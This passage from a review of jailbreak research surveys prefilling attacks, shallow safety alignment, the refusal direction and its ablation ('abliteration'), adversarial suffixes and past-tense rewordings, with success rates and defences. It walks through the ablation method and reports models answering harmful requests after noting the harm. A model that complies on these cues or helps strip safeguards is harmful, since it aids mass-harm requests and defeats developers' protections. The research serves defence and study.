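In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning objective so that training could alter the first five tokens of a reply only slightly, while leaving later tokens almost free. With this limit, fine-tuning the original model on harmful answers gave an ASR of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it. A weak limit at every position hardly helped (86.2%). A strong limit at every position kept the model safe but prevented it from learning some new tasks. For example, its accuracy on school mathematics problems was 2.1%, compared with 41.7% after normal fine-tuning. Protecting the first few tokens therefore gave most of the benefit, which is good evidence that harmful fine-tuning does its damage there. The protection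 is useful to a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, but someone who has the weights can leave it out.

In *SafeThinker*, another team (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the recovery training on a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as one part of a larger defence. The ASR fell from 81.5% to 0.6% with ten prefilled tokens, from 23.0% to 6.6% for an attack that nests the request inside layers of fiction, and from 17.8% to 3.8% for a set of attacks from *Jailbroken*. On the untreated model, forty prefilled tokens worked less often than ten (68.5% against 81.5%). This fits the original account less well, because it shows that a longer harmful opening does not always make refusal less likely.

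### What happens inside the model

Qi and colleagues measured output probabilities, which show where in a reply safety training has an effect but not which computations produce that effect. Three studies from 2026 examined models' internals.

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, asked whether a prefilled model fails to notice that a request is harmful. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, an agreeable opening cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A probe reading the model's activations at the end of the prompt still gave the requests it answered an average harmfulness score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. This is less of a discovery than it sounds, as Kwon acknowledges. These models process text from left to right, so words added to the reply cannot change what the model has already computed for the prompt. The useful finding is that the model had registered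 the harm strongly and complied anyway. (Later work on harmfulness and refusal as separate signals makes this less strange.)

The next experiments tested which part of the reply matters. Kwon added a "harmful" direction to the activations of a prefilled reply, covering the prefilled tokens and the 18 that followed. Adding it throughout the reply restored refusal for 41% of requests, and adding it only in the first half restored 42%. Adding it only in the second half restored 6%, even at double strength, and adding it only at the point where the model starts to write restored 9%. Part of the effect came from simply disturbing the activations, since random directions of the same size restored 14% on average in a similar test, compared with 48% for the "harmful" one. The difference between the two halves still supports Qi and colleagues' emphasis on early tokens, though the results suggest that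 a stretch of several tokens matters more than the first one.

Kwon then blocked attention from the early part of the reply to the prefilled words. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of replies containing harmful instructions fell from 51% to 18%. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt had almost no effect.

The most informative comparison used the pretrained version of the same model, which has no safety training. Blocking attention to the prefilled words reduced its harmful output too, from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. In a 7-billion-parameter pretrained model, harmful output fell similarly, from 68% to 30%. Prefilling therefore seems to work mainly because models tend to continue a text the way it began, not because it switches off a special safety mechanism. Safety training did make some difference, since the chat model shifted probability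 towards refusal words about eight times as strongly as the pretrained one when Kwon blocked the attention.

These results support an explanation that Wei and colleagues had already proposed in *Jailbroken* in 2023, that an agreeable opening works because a refusal would rarely follow one in pretraining text. Kwon's experiments are much better evidence for that explanation than anyone had then, but they would not have led an attacker or a developer to expect a different attack.

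Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, describe a more active contest between parts of a model. Their attack closely resembles prefilling. It takes an instruction that invites the model to continue and moves it from inside the user's message to just after the end of the message. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, they looked for attention heads that contributed to the attack's success and switched them off one at a time. They called a head a "safety head" if switching it off made the attack work more often, and a "continuation head" if switching it off made the attack work less often. Amplifying three safety heads lowered the ASR on one test set from 16.0% to 4.4%, and amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. The pattern was the same on two other test sets.

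Kwon, by contrast, removed the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B one at a time and found that the model still refused every ordinary harmful request. The two results are compatible, because a model may have many overlapping ways to refuse a plain request and still depend on a few heads when an attack makes refusal uncertain. Deng and colleagues capped replies at 32 tokens, so their figures are a better measure of whether a model starts to comply than of how much harmful detail it would give.

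Some safety tests also force the start of a model's reply, though in a different way. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, studied a widely used set of questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Its usual multiple-choice format requires the model to reply with the letter of an answer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B almost never refused in this format, even on questions they often refused without the options. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18, and no refusal developed. With open-ended questions, the probability of a refusal rose gradually from about layer 11.

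Epifantsev and colleagues also switched off the ten attention heads in Llama that contributed most to choosing a letter. The probability of a word that typically starts a refusal rose from about 0.007 to 0.05, while switching off random heads in the same layers made little difference. The effect was small, and the correct letter remained far more likely, at about 0.64. The evidence from Qwen was weaker still. Other researchers had already shown that multiple-choice wording bypasses refusal, so this explanation also came after the attack.

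The three studies come from separate groups and agree that a model's tendency to complete the text in front of it can override refusal, but all three are small. Kwon worked alone and did most of the detailed experiments on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, checking some on a second small model. Prefilling also worked on larger models, cutting refusals from 98% to 24% on one with 7 billion parameters and from 100% to 15% on one with 14 billion. However, blocking attention did not clearly restore refusals in the 7-billion-parameter chat model. The other two groups each used two models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The studies do not establish how refusal works in the largest models.

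### Prefilling today

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, February 2026) provides much better evidence on whether large models are still vulnerable. It tested 50 open models, some with hundreds of billions of parameters. The tests used 179 requests, mostly about weapons capable of mass casualties, and 23 kinds of opening, with five versions of each kind for every request. A reply counted as a success only if two judge models agreed that it gave substantial help.

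The most effective single kind of opening worked on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% of requests to Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and two other recent models. With all 23 kinds available, the success rate approached 100% for nearly every model. Using all 23 meant up to 115 attempts per request, so the fair comparison is with 115 attempts without prefilling. Under that condition, DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful help on 83% of requests, so prefilling explains less of its result. Kimi-K2-Thinking refused far more reliably until its replies were prefilled. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones in the same family.

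How well prefilling worked depended on the opening. A generic agreeable opening worked on only 19.6% of requests on average across six models, while one that mentioned the topic worked on 47.1%. The best kinds were more elaborate and averaged between 67% and 74%. Developers may have trained newer models against the simplest openings, although Struppek and colleagues did not test this.

When a model reasons before it answers, an attacker can prefill either the reasoning or the answer. Several models wrote harmful instructions in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successful attacks because the harmful material in the reasoning was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code. These late refusals suggest that refusal can return at the start of a new section of the reply, as one would expect if it depends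 on how a section opens.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B resisted better than most models when the attacker prefilled its reasoning, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 25% across all 23 kinds of opening. The ASR was at least 99% when the attacker skipped the reasoning and prefilled the answer. Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant overall, with an ASR of 75% across all kinds of opening. A tailored opening that imitated its reasoning about harm reached 54.8% by itself, and 83.8% when the researchers also cut the reasoning short.

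Anyone who runs an open model can prefill its replies, but Vega and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a hosted service can block the attack by accepting text only for the user's side of the conversation. In 2024, Qi and colleagues noted that Anthropic let users prefill Claude's replies. Struppek and colleagues wrote in 2026 that several providers, which they did not name, supported prefilling through their programming interfaces. The risk for hosted models therefore depends as much on the design of the service as on the depth of the model's training.

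### Verdicts on the four attacks

**Prefilling attacks were explained afterwards.** Zhang and colleagues forced models to begin their answers agreeably two months before Lin and colleagues published the first token-by-token comparison, and eight months before Qi and colleagues' paper. Lin and colleagues published slightly earlier than Vega and colleagues, but they gave no warning about harmful requests. The advance warning came from the behavioural account in *Jailbroken*. The related attack by Zhao and colleagues is "built from the account", since they measured where safety training has its effect and designed the attack around the result. Qi and colleagues gave developers good reason to expect that later models would stay vulnerable unless training changed, and the 2026 tests support this, but their forecast concerned an attack that was already known.

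Qi and colleagues explained adversarial suffixes only in part, and almost a year after the attack appeared. Their explanation covers why forcing the opening of a response helps an attacker, but not which strings of gibberish will force it. After the recovery training, suffixes still succeeded on 18% to 19% of requests, far more than prefilling did.

**Repeated sampling was explained afterwards.** This explanation has stronger support because the recovery training included nothing resembling the attack, yet it cut the attack's success rate from 84.3% to 1.0% on one test set and from 54.9% to 11.3% on the other.

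The fine-tuning attack was public by October 2023, and the explanation came afterwards. Deeper refusals gave only modest protection against deliberate fine-tuning, but limiting how much fine-tuning could change the first five output tokens prevented most of the damage, which supports the claim that safety is lost in those tokens.

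## June 2024: a single direction that controls refusal

Qi and colleagues measured where safety training takes effect in a reply, but not what inside the model makes it refuse. In the same month, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported that one direction in the residual stream controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models. Removing it made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

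The paper came out on 17 June 2024, but Arditi and colleagues had already announced the main result on 27 April in a post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. The April date therefore determines which jailbreaks the finding could have anticipated.

Two of the researchers had also written *Refusal mechanisms*, the December 2023 search for attention heads that produce refusal. According to the April post, the team kept looking for a complete "refusal circuit" and found its rough outlines but learned little about refusal from them. They then stopped tracing individual components and looked for a single feature that many different harmful requests might share.

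### Finding the direction

The method starts with two sets of requests, one harmful and one harmless. Arditi and colleagues used 128 of each. They ran the model on every request and recorded the residual stream at each layer, at the few tokens that come after the request. Chat software inserts these tokens to mark where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins, and by that point the model has processed the whole request. For each layer and token position, the researchers then calculated

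*r* = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests).

Averaging cancels much of what is specific to any one request, such as whether it is about passports or poison. It leaves mostly what the harmful requests share and the harmless ones lack.

This produces 160 candidates for a model with 32 layers and five tokens after the request. To choose one, the researchers tried each candidate on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They discarded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, any that failed to induce refusal when added, and any whose removal noticeably changed the model's predictions for harmless requests. From the rest, they chose the one whose removal reduced refusal most.

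Generating full replies for every candidate would have been slow, so they used a shortcut. If *P* is the total probability that the reply starts with a token typical of refusals, their measure of refusal was

log [*P* / (1 − *P*)].

The choice of direction therefore depended on the first token of the reply, where Qi and colleagues found that safety training has much of its effect.

Arditi and colleagues say this procedure relies on rules of thumb and is probably not the best available. They present the paper as proof that such a direction exists. Researchers still use the basic method. In November 2026, Epifantsev and colleagues also subtracted averages to extract directions from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but they sorted requests by whether the model had refused them.

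### Removing it and adding it

To remove the direction, the researchers first rescale *r* to length one and call the result r̂. They then replace every activation *x* with

*x*′ = *x* − r̂r̂ᵀ*x*.

The term r̂ᵀ*x* in the formula is the score from the earlier toy example. Multiplying r̂ by that score gives the part of *x* that lies along the direction, and *directional ablation* subtracts that part from *x*.

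Suppose each activation contains only two numbers. Activations for harmful requests average (4, 5) and those for harmless ones average (1, 1), so *r* = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). A request with activation *x* = (5, 0) has a score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3, and the part of *x* along the direction is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4). Subtracting this part leaves *x*′ = (3.2, −2.4).

The new score along r̂ is 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0. The edit doesn't change information perpendicular to r̂. For example, the activation scores 4 along (0.8, −0.6) both before and after. A real model has thousands of these perpendicular directions, which is why it can stop refusing and still write good code.

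Arditi and colleagues ablate the direction at every layer and every token position, because otherwise a later layer could write it back into the residual stream. To add the direction, they only need to add *r* at the layer it came from. In the two-number example, this moves the average harmless activation from (1, 1) to (4, 5), the average for harmful requests.

Anyone with the model's weights can make the removal permanent by applying the same subtraction to the weights that write to the residual stream. The model can then no longer write anything along r̂, which has the same effect on its behavior as ablating the direction at runtime. The edit requires no further training and no examples of harmful answers.

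### Results on 13 models

The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues tested ablation on 100 harmful requests that they had not used to find the direction. They counted refusals by looking for stock phrases and used a separate model, Llama Guard 2, to judge whether each reply was unsafe. Ablation sharply reduced refusals and increased unsafe replies in all 13 models.

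Adding the direction made the models refuse ordinary instructions. In one example from the April post, a user asks Gemma 7B for five books about machine learning, and the model replies that providing them would be unethical and potentially harmful.

The second result was less novel than the first. The April post cites *Representation Engineering*, which had already added a harmfulness direction to Vicuna-13B and raised its refusals of harmless requests by 8 percentage points. Removing refusal had proved harder. The post cites an earlier attempt at steering that changed a model's multiple-choice answers but did not reliably prevent refusals in free-form text. The new contribution was a simple method for removing refusal that worked on every model tried.

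Arditi and colleagues found that the edited models scored almost the same as the originals on most tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating popular falsehoods. Scores on it fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which safety-trained models are likely to be guarded about, so removing refusal may directly affect the answers.

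### Llama 2 and its system prompt

Arditi and colleagues also compared the weight edit with other jailbreaks on HarmBench, a public test of attacks on chat models. HarmBench runs each model with its default *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the software places before the conversation, but the researchers also reported results without it. The table gives the weight edit's attack success rate (ASR) on 159 harmful requests, in per cent.

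| Model | With system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0 | 79.2 |

On Qwen 7B, the edit did about as well as searching for a new adversarial suffix for every request, which had an attack success rate of 79.5%. On Llama-2 7B with its system prompt, the suffix search did better than the edit, with a success rate of 34.5%.

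Llama 2's default prompt is a long instruction to be safe and avoid harmful content, while Qwen's only describes a helpful assistant. An edited Llama 2 can presumably still follow a written instruction to avoid harm, as it follows an instruction to answer in French.

This hardly matters to an attacker, because anyone who can edit the weights can also leave out the system prompt, but it matters more for the explanation. After the edit, the model cannot write anything along the refusal direction, yet Llama-2 70B still gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of requests when its system prompt was present. So a model can decline without using this direction. The paper's title fairly describes how these models refuse by default, but it is too strong as a claim about every way they can decline. Later studies found further directions that affect refusal, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language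 Models* (2026) found different directions for different categories of refusal.

### Stripping refusal from open models

The paper's most practical claim is that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals. The verdict here is "built from the account", because the researchers designed the weight edit around the direction they had found. The edit's success is strong evidence that the direction has a causal role in refusal.

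It is weaker evidence of foresight, because people already knew that safety training in open models was easy to undo. In October 2023, *Shadow Alignment* (2023) showed that an hour of fine-tuning on 100 malicious examples, using one graphics processor, subverted safety-trained models from five organisations. The same month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent less than $200 to reduce Llama 2-Chat 70B's refusals to about 1% on two tests (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*). By July 2024, according to Volkov (2024, *Badllama 3*), undoing Llama 3 70B's safety training by fine-tuning cost under $2.50, and a public version of the model with its refusal direction removed had appeared within 20 days of the model's release.

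Arditi and colleagues cited the earlier fine-tuning work when they argued that publishing their method created no new risk. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, had assumed that anyone who really wanted an unrestricted model would fine-tune one, but later wrote in a comment on the April post, "I was wrong on that one—there was real demand!" By then, about 5,000 models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, had "abliterated" in their names, a word hobbyists coined for models with the refusal direction removed. Three of them had more than 100,000 downloads each. Nanda guessed that the method spread because it was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning and because other people wrote good software and tutorials for it. Nanda also thought that jailbroken open models would have been available without it.

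*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026), the most detailed count of such models, identified 3,471 original models on Hugging Face that someone had altered to remove safeguards between January 2024 and early March 2026. The total includes fine-tuned models as well as ablated ones. Other users had repackaged each an average of 2.4 times, usually in compressed formats that run on home computers, so deleting the original does little to reduce a model's availability.

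Production rose from about 89 new models per month before November 2025 to about 338 per month afterwards. 10a Labs attributes the jump to a free tool that automates the removal of refusal directions. The tool accounted for more than half of new models in early 2026. The counts are approximate because a language model classified the entries and nobody checked its classifications against human labels.

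10a Labs also found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended an altered model, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The number of new projects began to rise in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool appeared and after improvements to a service that makes models easy to download and run. Making altered models easier to install therefore seems to have mattered more for actual use than making refusal easier to remove.

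There is now also a commercial market. On 31 August 2026, the startup Abliteration released a version of GLM-5.3, a large Chinese open model, with its refusals removed by what the company calls "orthogonalization". 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, reports the company's statement that the model kept its reasoning and programming abilities.

In April 2024, Arditi and colleagues were unsure whether their finding would hold for larger or differently trained models. So far it has held up well. A developer who read the paper in 2024 had good reason to expect that refusal in the next open model would be just as easy to remove. But this was a known attack that requires access to the model's weights. The finding did not similarly help developers anticipate the jailbreak prompts a person might type into a chat window.

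### What one suffix did to the direction

Arditi and colleagues also used the direction to study a jailbreak that needs only text, the adversarial suffix. They tested Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their 13 models, with one suffix that worked on many different requests. They gave the model 128 harmful requests in three versions: as written, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length.

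At each layer, they measured the *cosine similarity* between the refusal direction and the activation at the last token, which is the score along the direction divided by the length of the activation. It is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was high for harmful requests and stayed high when a random suffix was added. Adding the adversarial suffix reduced it to roughly the level of harmless requests.

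The researchers then looked at the attention heads that normally write most strongly along the refusal direction. With the adversarial suffix, those heads wrote much less along it, and their attention at the last token shifted from the request to the suffix. The suffix therefore seems to work partly by drawing attention away from the words that would otherwise trigger refusal.

The verdict for adversarial suffixes is "explained afterwards", because Zou and colleagues had published the attack in July 2023. However, the researchers found the direction using ordinary requests without suffixes and then applied it unchanged to the suffix, so they did not tailor the explanation to the attack. On Worrall's view, this counts in the explanation's favour even though it came later. The random suffix served as a control, showing that extra text alone does not produce the effect.

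The main weakness is the size of the sample, which Arditi and colleagues acknowledge is limited to one model and one example suffix. Testing 128 requests shows that this suffix affects many requests in the same way, but not that other suffixes or other models behave similarly. They also say that their analysis doesn't fully explain how suffixes work. Later studies of thousands of suffixes support both parts of the explanation. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found that suffixes which push activations away from the refusal direction are more likely to work on new requests. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) found that the shift in attention is stronger in suffixes that work on more requests.

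The explanation does not fully account for every jailbreak. *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, also from June 2024, measured how various jailbreaks changed a model's alignment with a harmfulness direction, which induced refusal when the researchers added it to harmless questions. Most jailbreaks reduced the alignment substantially, but one role-play prompt reduced it less on Qwen 14B and still succeeded 96.88% of the time. The reductions were largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. Low alignment with such a direction may be enough to prevent refusal, but it does not seem necessary.

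### A disagreement about what suffixes hide

In Qwen 1.8B, the suffix made harmful requests look almost harmless along the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues note that this conflicts with *Representation Engineering*, in which a harmfulness direction in Vicuna-13B still classified requests accurately when a suffix was present.

The two papers used different models and suffixes, which alone might explain the conflict. They also measured different things. Accuracy depends only on whether harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones, and a suffix can shrink the gap without closing it. Suppose harmful requests normally score 6, harmless ones 1, and the model refuses anything above 4. A suffix that lowers the harmful score to 3 will prevent refusal, but a classifier with a cut-off of 2 will still label every request correctly. This would fit the earlier paper's finding that amplifying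 the harmfulness signal restored most of the lost refusals.

A third possibility is that the two directions represent different things, which Arditi and colleagues allow for. They call theirs the "refusal direction" because of what it does, and say it might actually represent harm, danger or something with no simple interpretation. Their method cannot settle what it represents, because the model refused almost all of the harmful requests they averaged, so the difference between the averages mixes harmfulness with refusal. Later work, which *Minionese* (2026) summarises, found separate directions for the two. If that is right, a suffix could suppress one and leave the other largely intact.

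The disagreement affects what a developer should do. If the model still represents a request as harmful, a probe could catch an attack that the model fails to refuse. But a probe on the same activations will also fail if the suffix has suppressed that representation.

### Why the direction does not identify jailbreak prompts

Arditi and colleagues conclude more generally that their findings show how brittle current safety training is. This is reasonable, but it counts as a "silent" forecast because they don't name any kind of input.

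Researchers could control refusal precisely but could not say which prompts would avoid it. As the toy example showed, the wordings that keep the score low depend on how the earlier layers process text, which the direction doesn't describe. In the April post, the team said it did not fully understand how the model computes the direction from harmful text, or how the direction then leads to the words of a refusal.

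Take r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) again, and suppose that the model refuses whenever the score is above 3. One wording of a request produces the activation (5, 2), which scores 4.6, so the model refuses. Another produces (4, −1), which scores 1.6, so the model answers. Someone who knows r̂ can use it to disable refusal, but can't tell from r̂ alone which wordings will produce activations that score too low to trigger it.

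The researchers' method adds to the problem. They found the direction by averaging over plain, direct requests in English, so it reflects what those requests have in common and contains no information about requests in unusual forms. Researchers later studied whether the same direction controls refusal in other languages.

Removing a direction is also much more drastic than anything a prompt can do. Ablation sets the score to zero at every layer and token, whatever the input. A prompt can only influence the score through the model's normal processing, and some activations that a researcher can create by hand may be impossible to produce with any text. The success of ablation therefore shows that the model would answer if its score were low enough, but not that an ordinary sentence can lower the score that far.

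The direction could still have helped with a search for weaknesses. A tester could reword harmful requests in different ways and measure which rewordings lower the score. The benefit would be modest, since the tester has to run the model anyway and could read the reply. But the score also shows how close the model came to answering, so the tester could use it to find a kind of rewording that weakens refusal before anyone finds a version that defeats it. The tester would need another source for the rewordings, such as the ideas about neglected formats in *Jailbroken*. Arditi and colleagues measured the score for one suffix and tried no rewordings.

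## July 2024: harmful requests put in the past tense

The papers on shallow alignment and the refusal direction were both public by the end of June 2024. The following month, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) published *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, which describes a jailbreak that neither paper mentions. The attacker rewrites a harmful instruction as a question about how people did the same thing in the past, using ordinary English that anyone can type into a chat window.

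Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that an earlier attack sometimes ended with a past-tense question. That attack, Crescendo (April 2024), approaches a harmful topic over several messages. Their paper showed that the past-tense question often works on its own.

### How well the attack worked

The researchers took 100 harmful requests from a public test set and had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each up to 20 times. An attack counted as successful if any rewording of the request got a harmful answer. GPT-4, Llama-3 70B and a simple rule-based program each scored the replies. The table gives attack success rates (ASR) in per cent. These are based on GPT-4's scores, except in the last column, which uses those of the stricter Llama judge. A later version of the paper added the two o1 models.

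| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense | Past tense, stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 | 47 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 74 | 59 | 51 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6 | 82 | 39 | 41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 42 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 | 65 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 94 | 56 |
| o1-mini | 3 | 84 | 45 | 50 |
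| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 56 | 50 |

Allowing 20 attempts raises these figures, but a single rewording already worked on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. For 12% of requests, all 20 attempts failed. If every request had the same 57% chance of success on each attempt, ten attempts would have been enough for almost all of them, so some requests resist this kind of rewording much better than others. The attack worked nearly every time on requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm, and less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that these last three kinds of request tend to contain conspicuous words that are enough to trigger a refusal.

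Llama-3 8B did best, but it was the only model the researchers ran with a system prompt written to encourage refusals. R2D2 did worst, even though its developers had trained it to resist adversarial suffixes. It was also the weakest model on direct requests, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but training against gibberish suffixes gave it little protection against grammatical questions.

Suffixes found on Vicuna worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o, according to the stricter judge. The past-tense attack worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of requests to GPT-4o. GPT-4o's resistance to the known attack therefore did not predict resistance to a much simpler one.

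Future-tense questions, tested as a control, worked much better than direct requests on most models, but usually less well than past-tense ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that harmful requests about future or hypothetical events may be more common in safety training data, or that models may treat questions about history as less harmful, but their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

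### Doubts about the o1 results

OpenAI trained its o1 models to reason about its usage policies before answering, which should help them recognize harmful requests despite a change of tense. In the summaries of their reasoning, the models often noted that a request might be harmful, but then answered it because it was about the past.

However, Andriushchenko and Flammarion doubt that the high success rates mean much. Many of the answers that the judges counted as harmful were general or had legitimate uses. For example, a model might explain how to write a certain kind of article without writing it, or describe a process without giving a detailed recipe. They concluded that reasoning had made the answers less informative but had not made refusal much more common.

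OpenAI had also placed a filter in front of the o1 models to block suspicious requests. It blocked 78% of the present-tense requests on average and 27% of the past-tense ones, although nobody had designed the rewordings to get past it.

### A fix that makes models refuse too much

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to see whether training could remove the weakness. They trained it on a mix of ordinary conversations and 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal. They then tested the model on the other 50 requests and measured over-refusal using harmless requests on similar topics.

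When refusals made up 2% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and the share of harmless requests the model refused rose from 3% to 6%. At 5%, the attack stopped working altogether, but the model refused 22% of harmless requests. At 30%, it refused 61%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion see this as confirmation that the attack belongs to Wei and colleagues' category of mismatched generalization. The confirmation is fairly weak, because training a model to refuse almost any attack would probably make that attack less effective.

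Andriushchenko and Flammarion were more puzzled that refusal training in English carried over poorly to the past tense, since earlier studies had found that it carries over fairly well to other languages. They suggested that models represent the same concept similarly in different languages but have to represent different tenses differently. They did not test this explanation, and they proposed it together with the attack, so it does not count as anticipating the attack.

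### What the existing accounts implied

Qi and colleagues' account of shallow alignment is about where a token falls in the reply, so it gives no reason to expect one wording of a request to work better than another. It can explain why a model that starts answering a past-tense question keeps going, but that explanation applies equally to any jailbreak that gets the model to start answering.

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, later tested whether training a model to recover from a harmful opening also makes it less sensitive to wording. On Gemma-2 9B, the gap in success rate between plain instructions and the most effective rewording was 25 percentage points before this training and 19 afterwards. Shallow alignment and sensitivity to wording therefore seem to be largely separate problems.

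If refusal works through the refusal direction, a rewording that gets a model to comply should usually lower the request's score along that direction. But nothing in Arditi and colleagues' results suggested that changing the tense would do so.

Mismatched generalization comes closest to anticipating this attack, since all these models understand the past tense and their safety training apparently did not cover it. But predicting the attack would also have required guessing that a model trained to refuse requests in one tense would not refuse them in another.

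### A search for the responsible attention heads

In September 2025, 14 months after the attack, Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, looked for its cause inside four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They searched for *circuits*, meaning small sets of components and connections that produce a particular behaviour. First they picked out requests that a model refused in the present tense but answered in the past tense, and others that it refused in both. They then compared the model's activations on the two versions of each request and scored every connection between components, roughly as

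score = (difference in the signal between the two versions) × (average effect of that signal on the output).

If the signal through a connection is 2 units stronger for the past-tense version, and each unit changes the output measure by 0.3 on average, the connection scores 0.6. A connection scores zero if it carries the same signal in both tenses or has no effect on the output.

Park and colleagues kept the highest-scoring connections and listed the attention heads that appeared only in the circuits for successful attacks. They found 7 to 11 such heads in each model. To test whether these heads mattered, they removed the heads' output and repeated the attack. They also developed a repair, which the last two columns of the table describe. All figures in the table are percentages.

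| Model | ASR before | ASR with heads removed | ASR after repair | Over-refusal before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | 29 | 8 | 28.9 → 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 | 41 | 8 | 12.9 → 70.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 | 34 | 19 | 70.5 → 88.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28 | 22 | 9 | 43.5 → 69.2 |

Removing the same number of random heads lowered the success rate by only 1 or 2 points, so the identified heads do contribute to the attack. But they account for only about a third of its success on Llama and a tenth on Gemma, where the difference is four requests out of 100.

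It is also unclear what the heads do. In the successful cases, the researchers had paired the past-tense request with a harmful answer and the present-tense request with a refusal. In the failed cases, they paired both requests with refusals. A head that appears only in the successful circuits might therefore help produce an answer and play no part in detecting tense.

Park and colleagues tested for tense directly by training probes on the heads' activations. The best two heads in Llama distinguished past from present with 73% and 77% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and some of the others did worse than guessing. Those two heads evidently carry some information about tense, though 77% is unimpressive for something a single verb often reveals. The researchers propose that the heads detect the past tense and signal to later parts of the model that the question is historical, which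 prevents a refusal. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

The repair has two stages. Park and colleagues first trained multipliers that strengthen or weaken each part of the identified heads' output, so that the model refused past-tense attacks. They then fine-tuned the whole model to refuse with those multipliers in place, and removed the multipliers afterward. This was meant to teach the model a way of refusing that doesn't depend on the vulnerable heads.

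The repair worked much better than removing the heads, but it also worked with randomly chosen heads. Training multipliers for ten random heads in Llama reduced the attack's success rate from 42% to 25%, a larger drop than the researchers got by removing the identified heads. Adding the second stage reduced it to 5%, lower than with the identified heads, but the over-refusal rate was 89.0% rather than 66.8%. Choosing the right heads therefore mainly reduced the number of harmless requests that the model refused, and the model still refused more than twice as many as before the repair. Park and colleagues also trained and tested on rewordings of the same 100 requests, so the results may overstate how well the repair would work on new ones.

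### Tense or grammar more generally?

The past-tense attack changes both a request's tense and its grammatical *mood*, turning an instruction into a question. Klerings and colleagues separated these changes by rewriting the same 100 requests in seven grammatical forms. They tested 16 open models with up to 70 billion parameters and allowed ten attempts per request.

Turning an instruction into a present-tense question made the models more likely to answer, and moving the question into the past made them more likely still. But hypothetical, conditional phrasing was the most effective form against every model, raising the success rate by 15 to 71 percentage points compared with plain instructions.

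To test whether training data causes this, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained Llama-3.1-8B in three ways: with no safety examples, with safety examples written only as instructions, and with safety examples in a mixture of forms. The table gives the models' attack success rates in per cent.

| Form of the request | No safety examples | Instructions only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 38 | 0 | 23 |
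| Present-tense question | 69 | 38 | 10 |
| Future-tense question | 76 | 40 | 11 |
| Past-tense question | 86 | 58 | 10 |
| Conditional | 90 | 85 | 8 |

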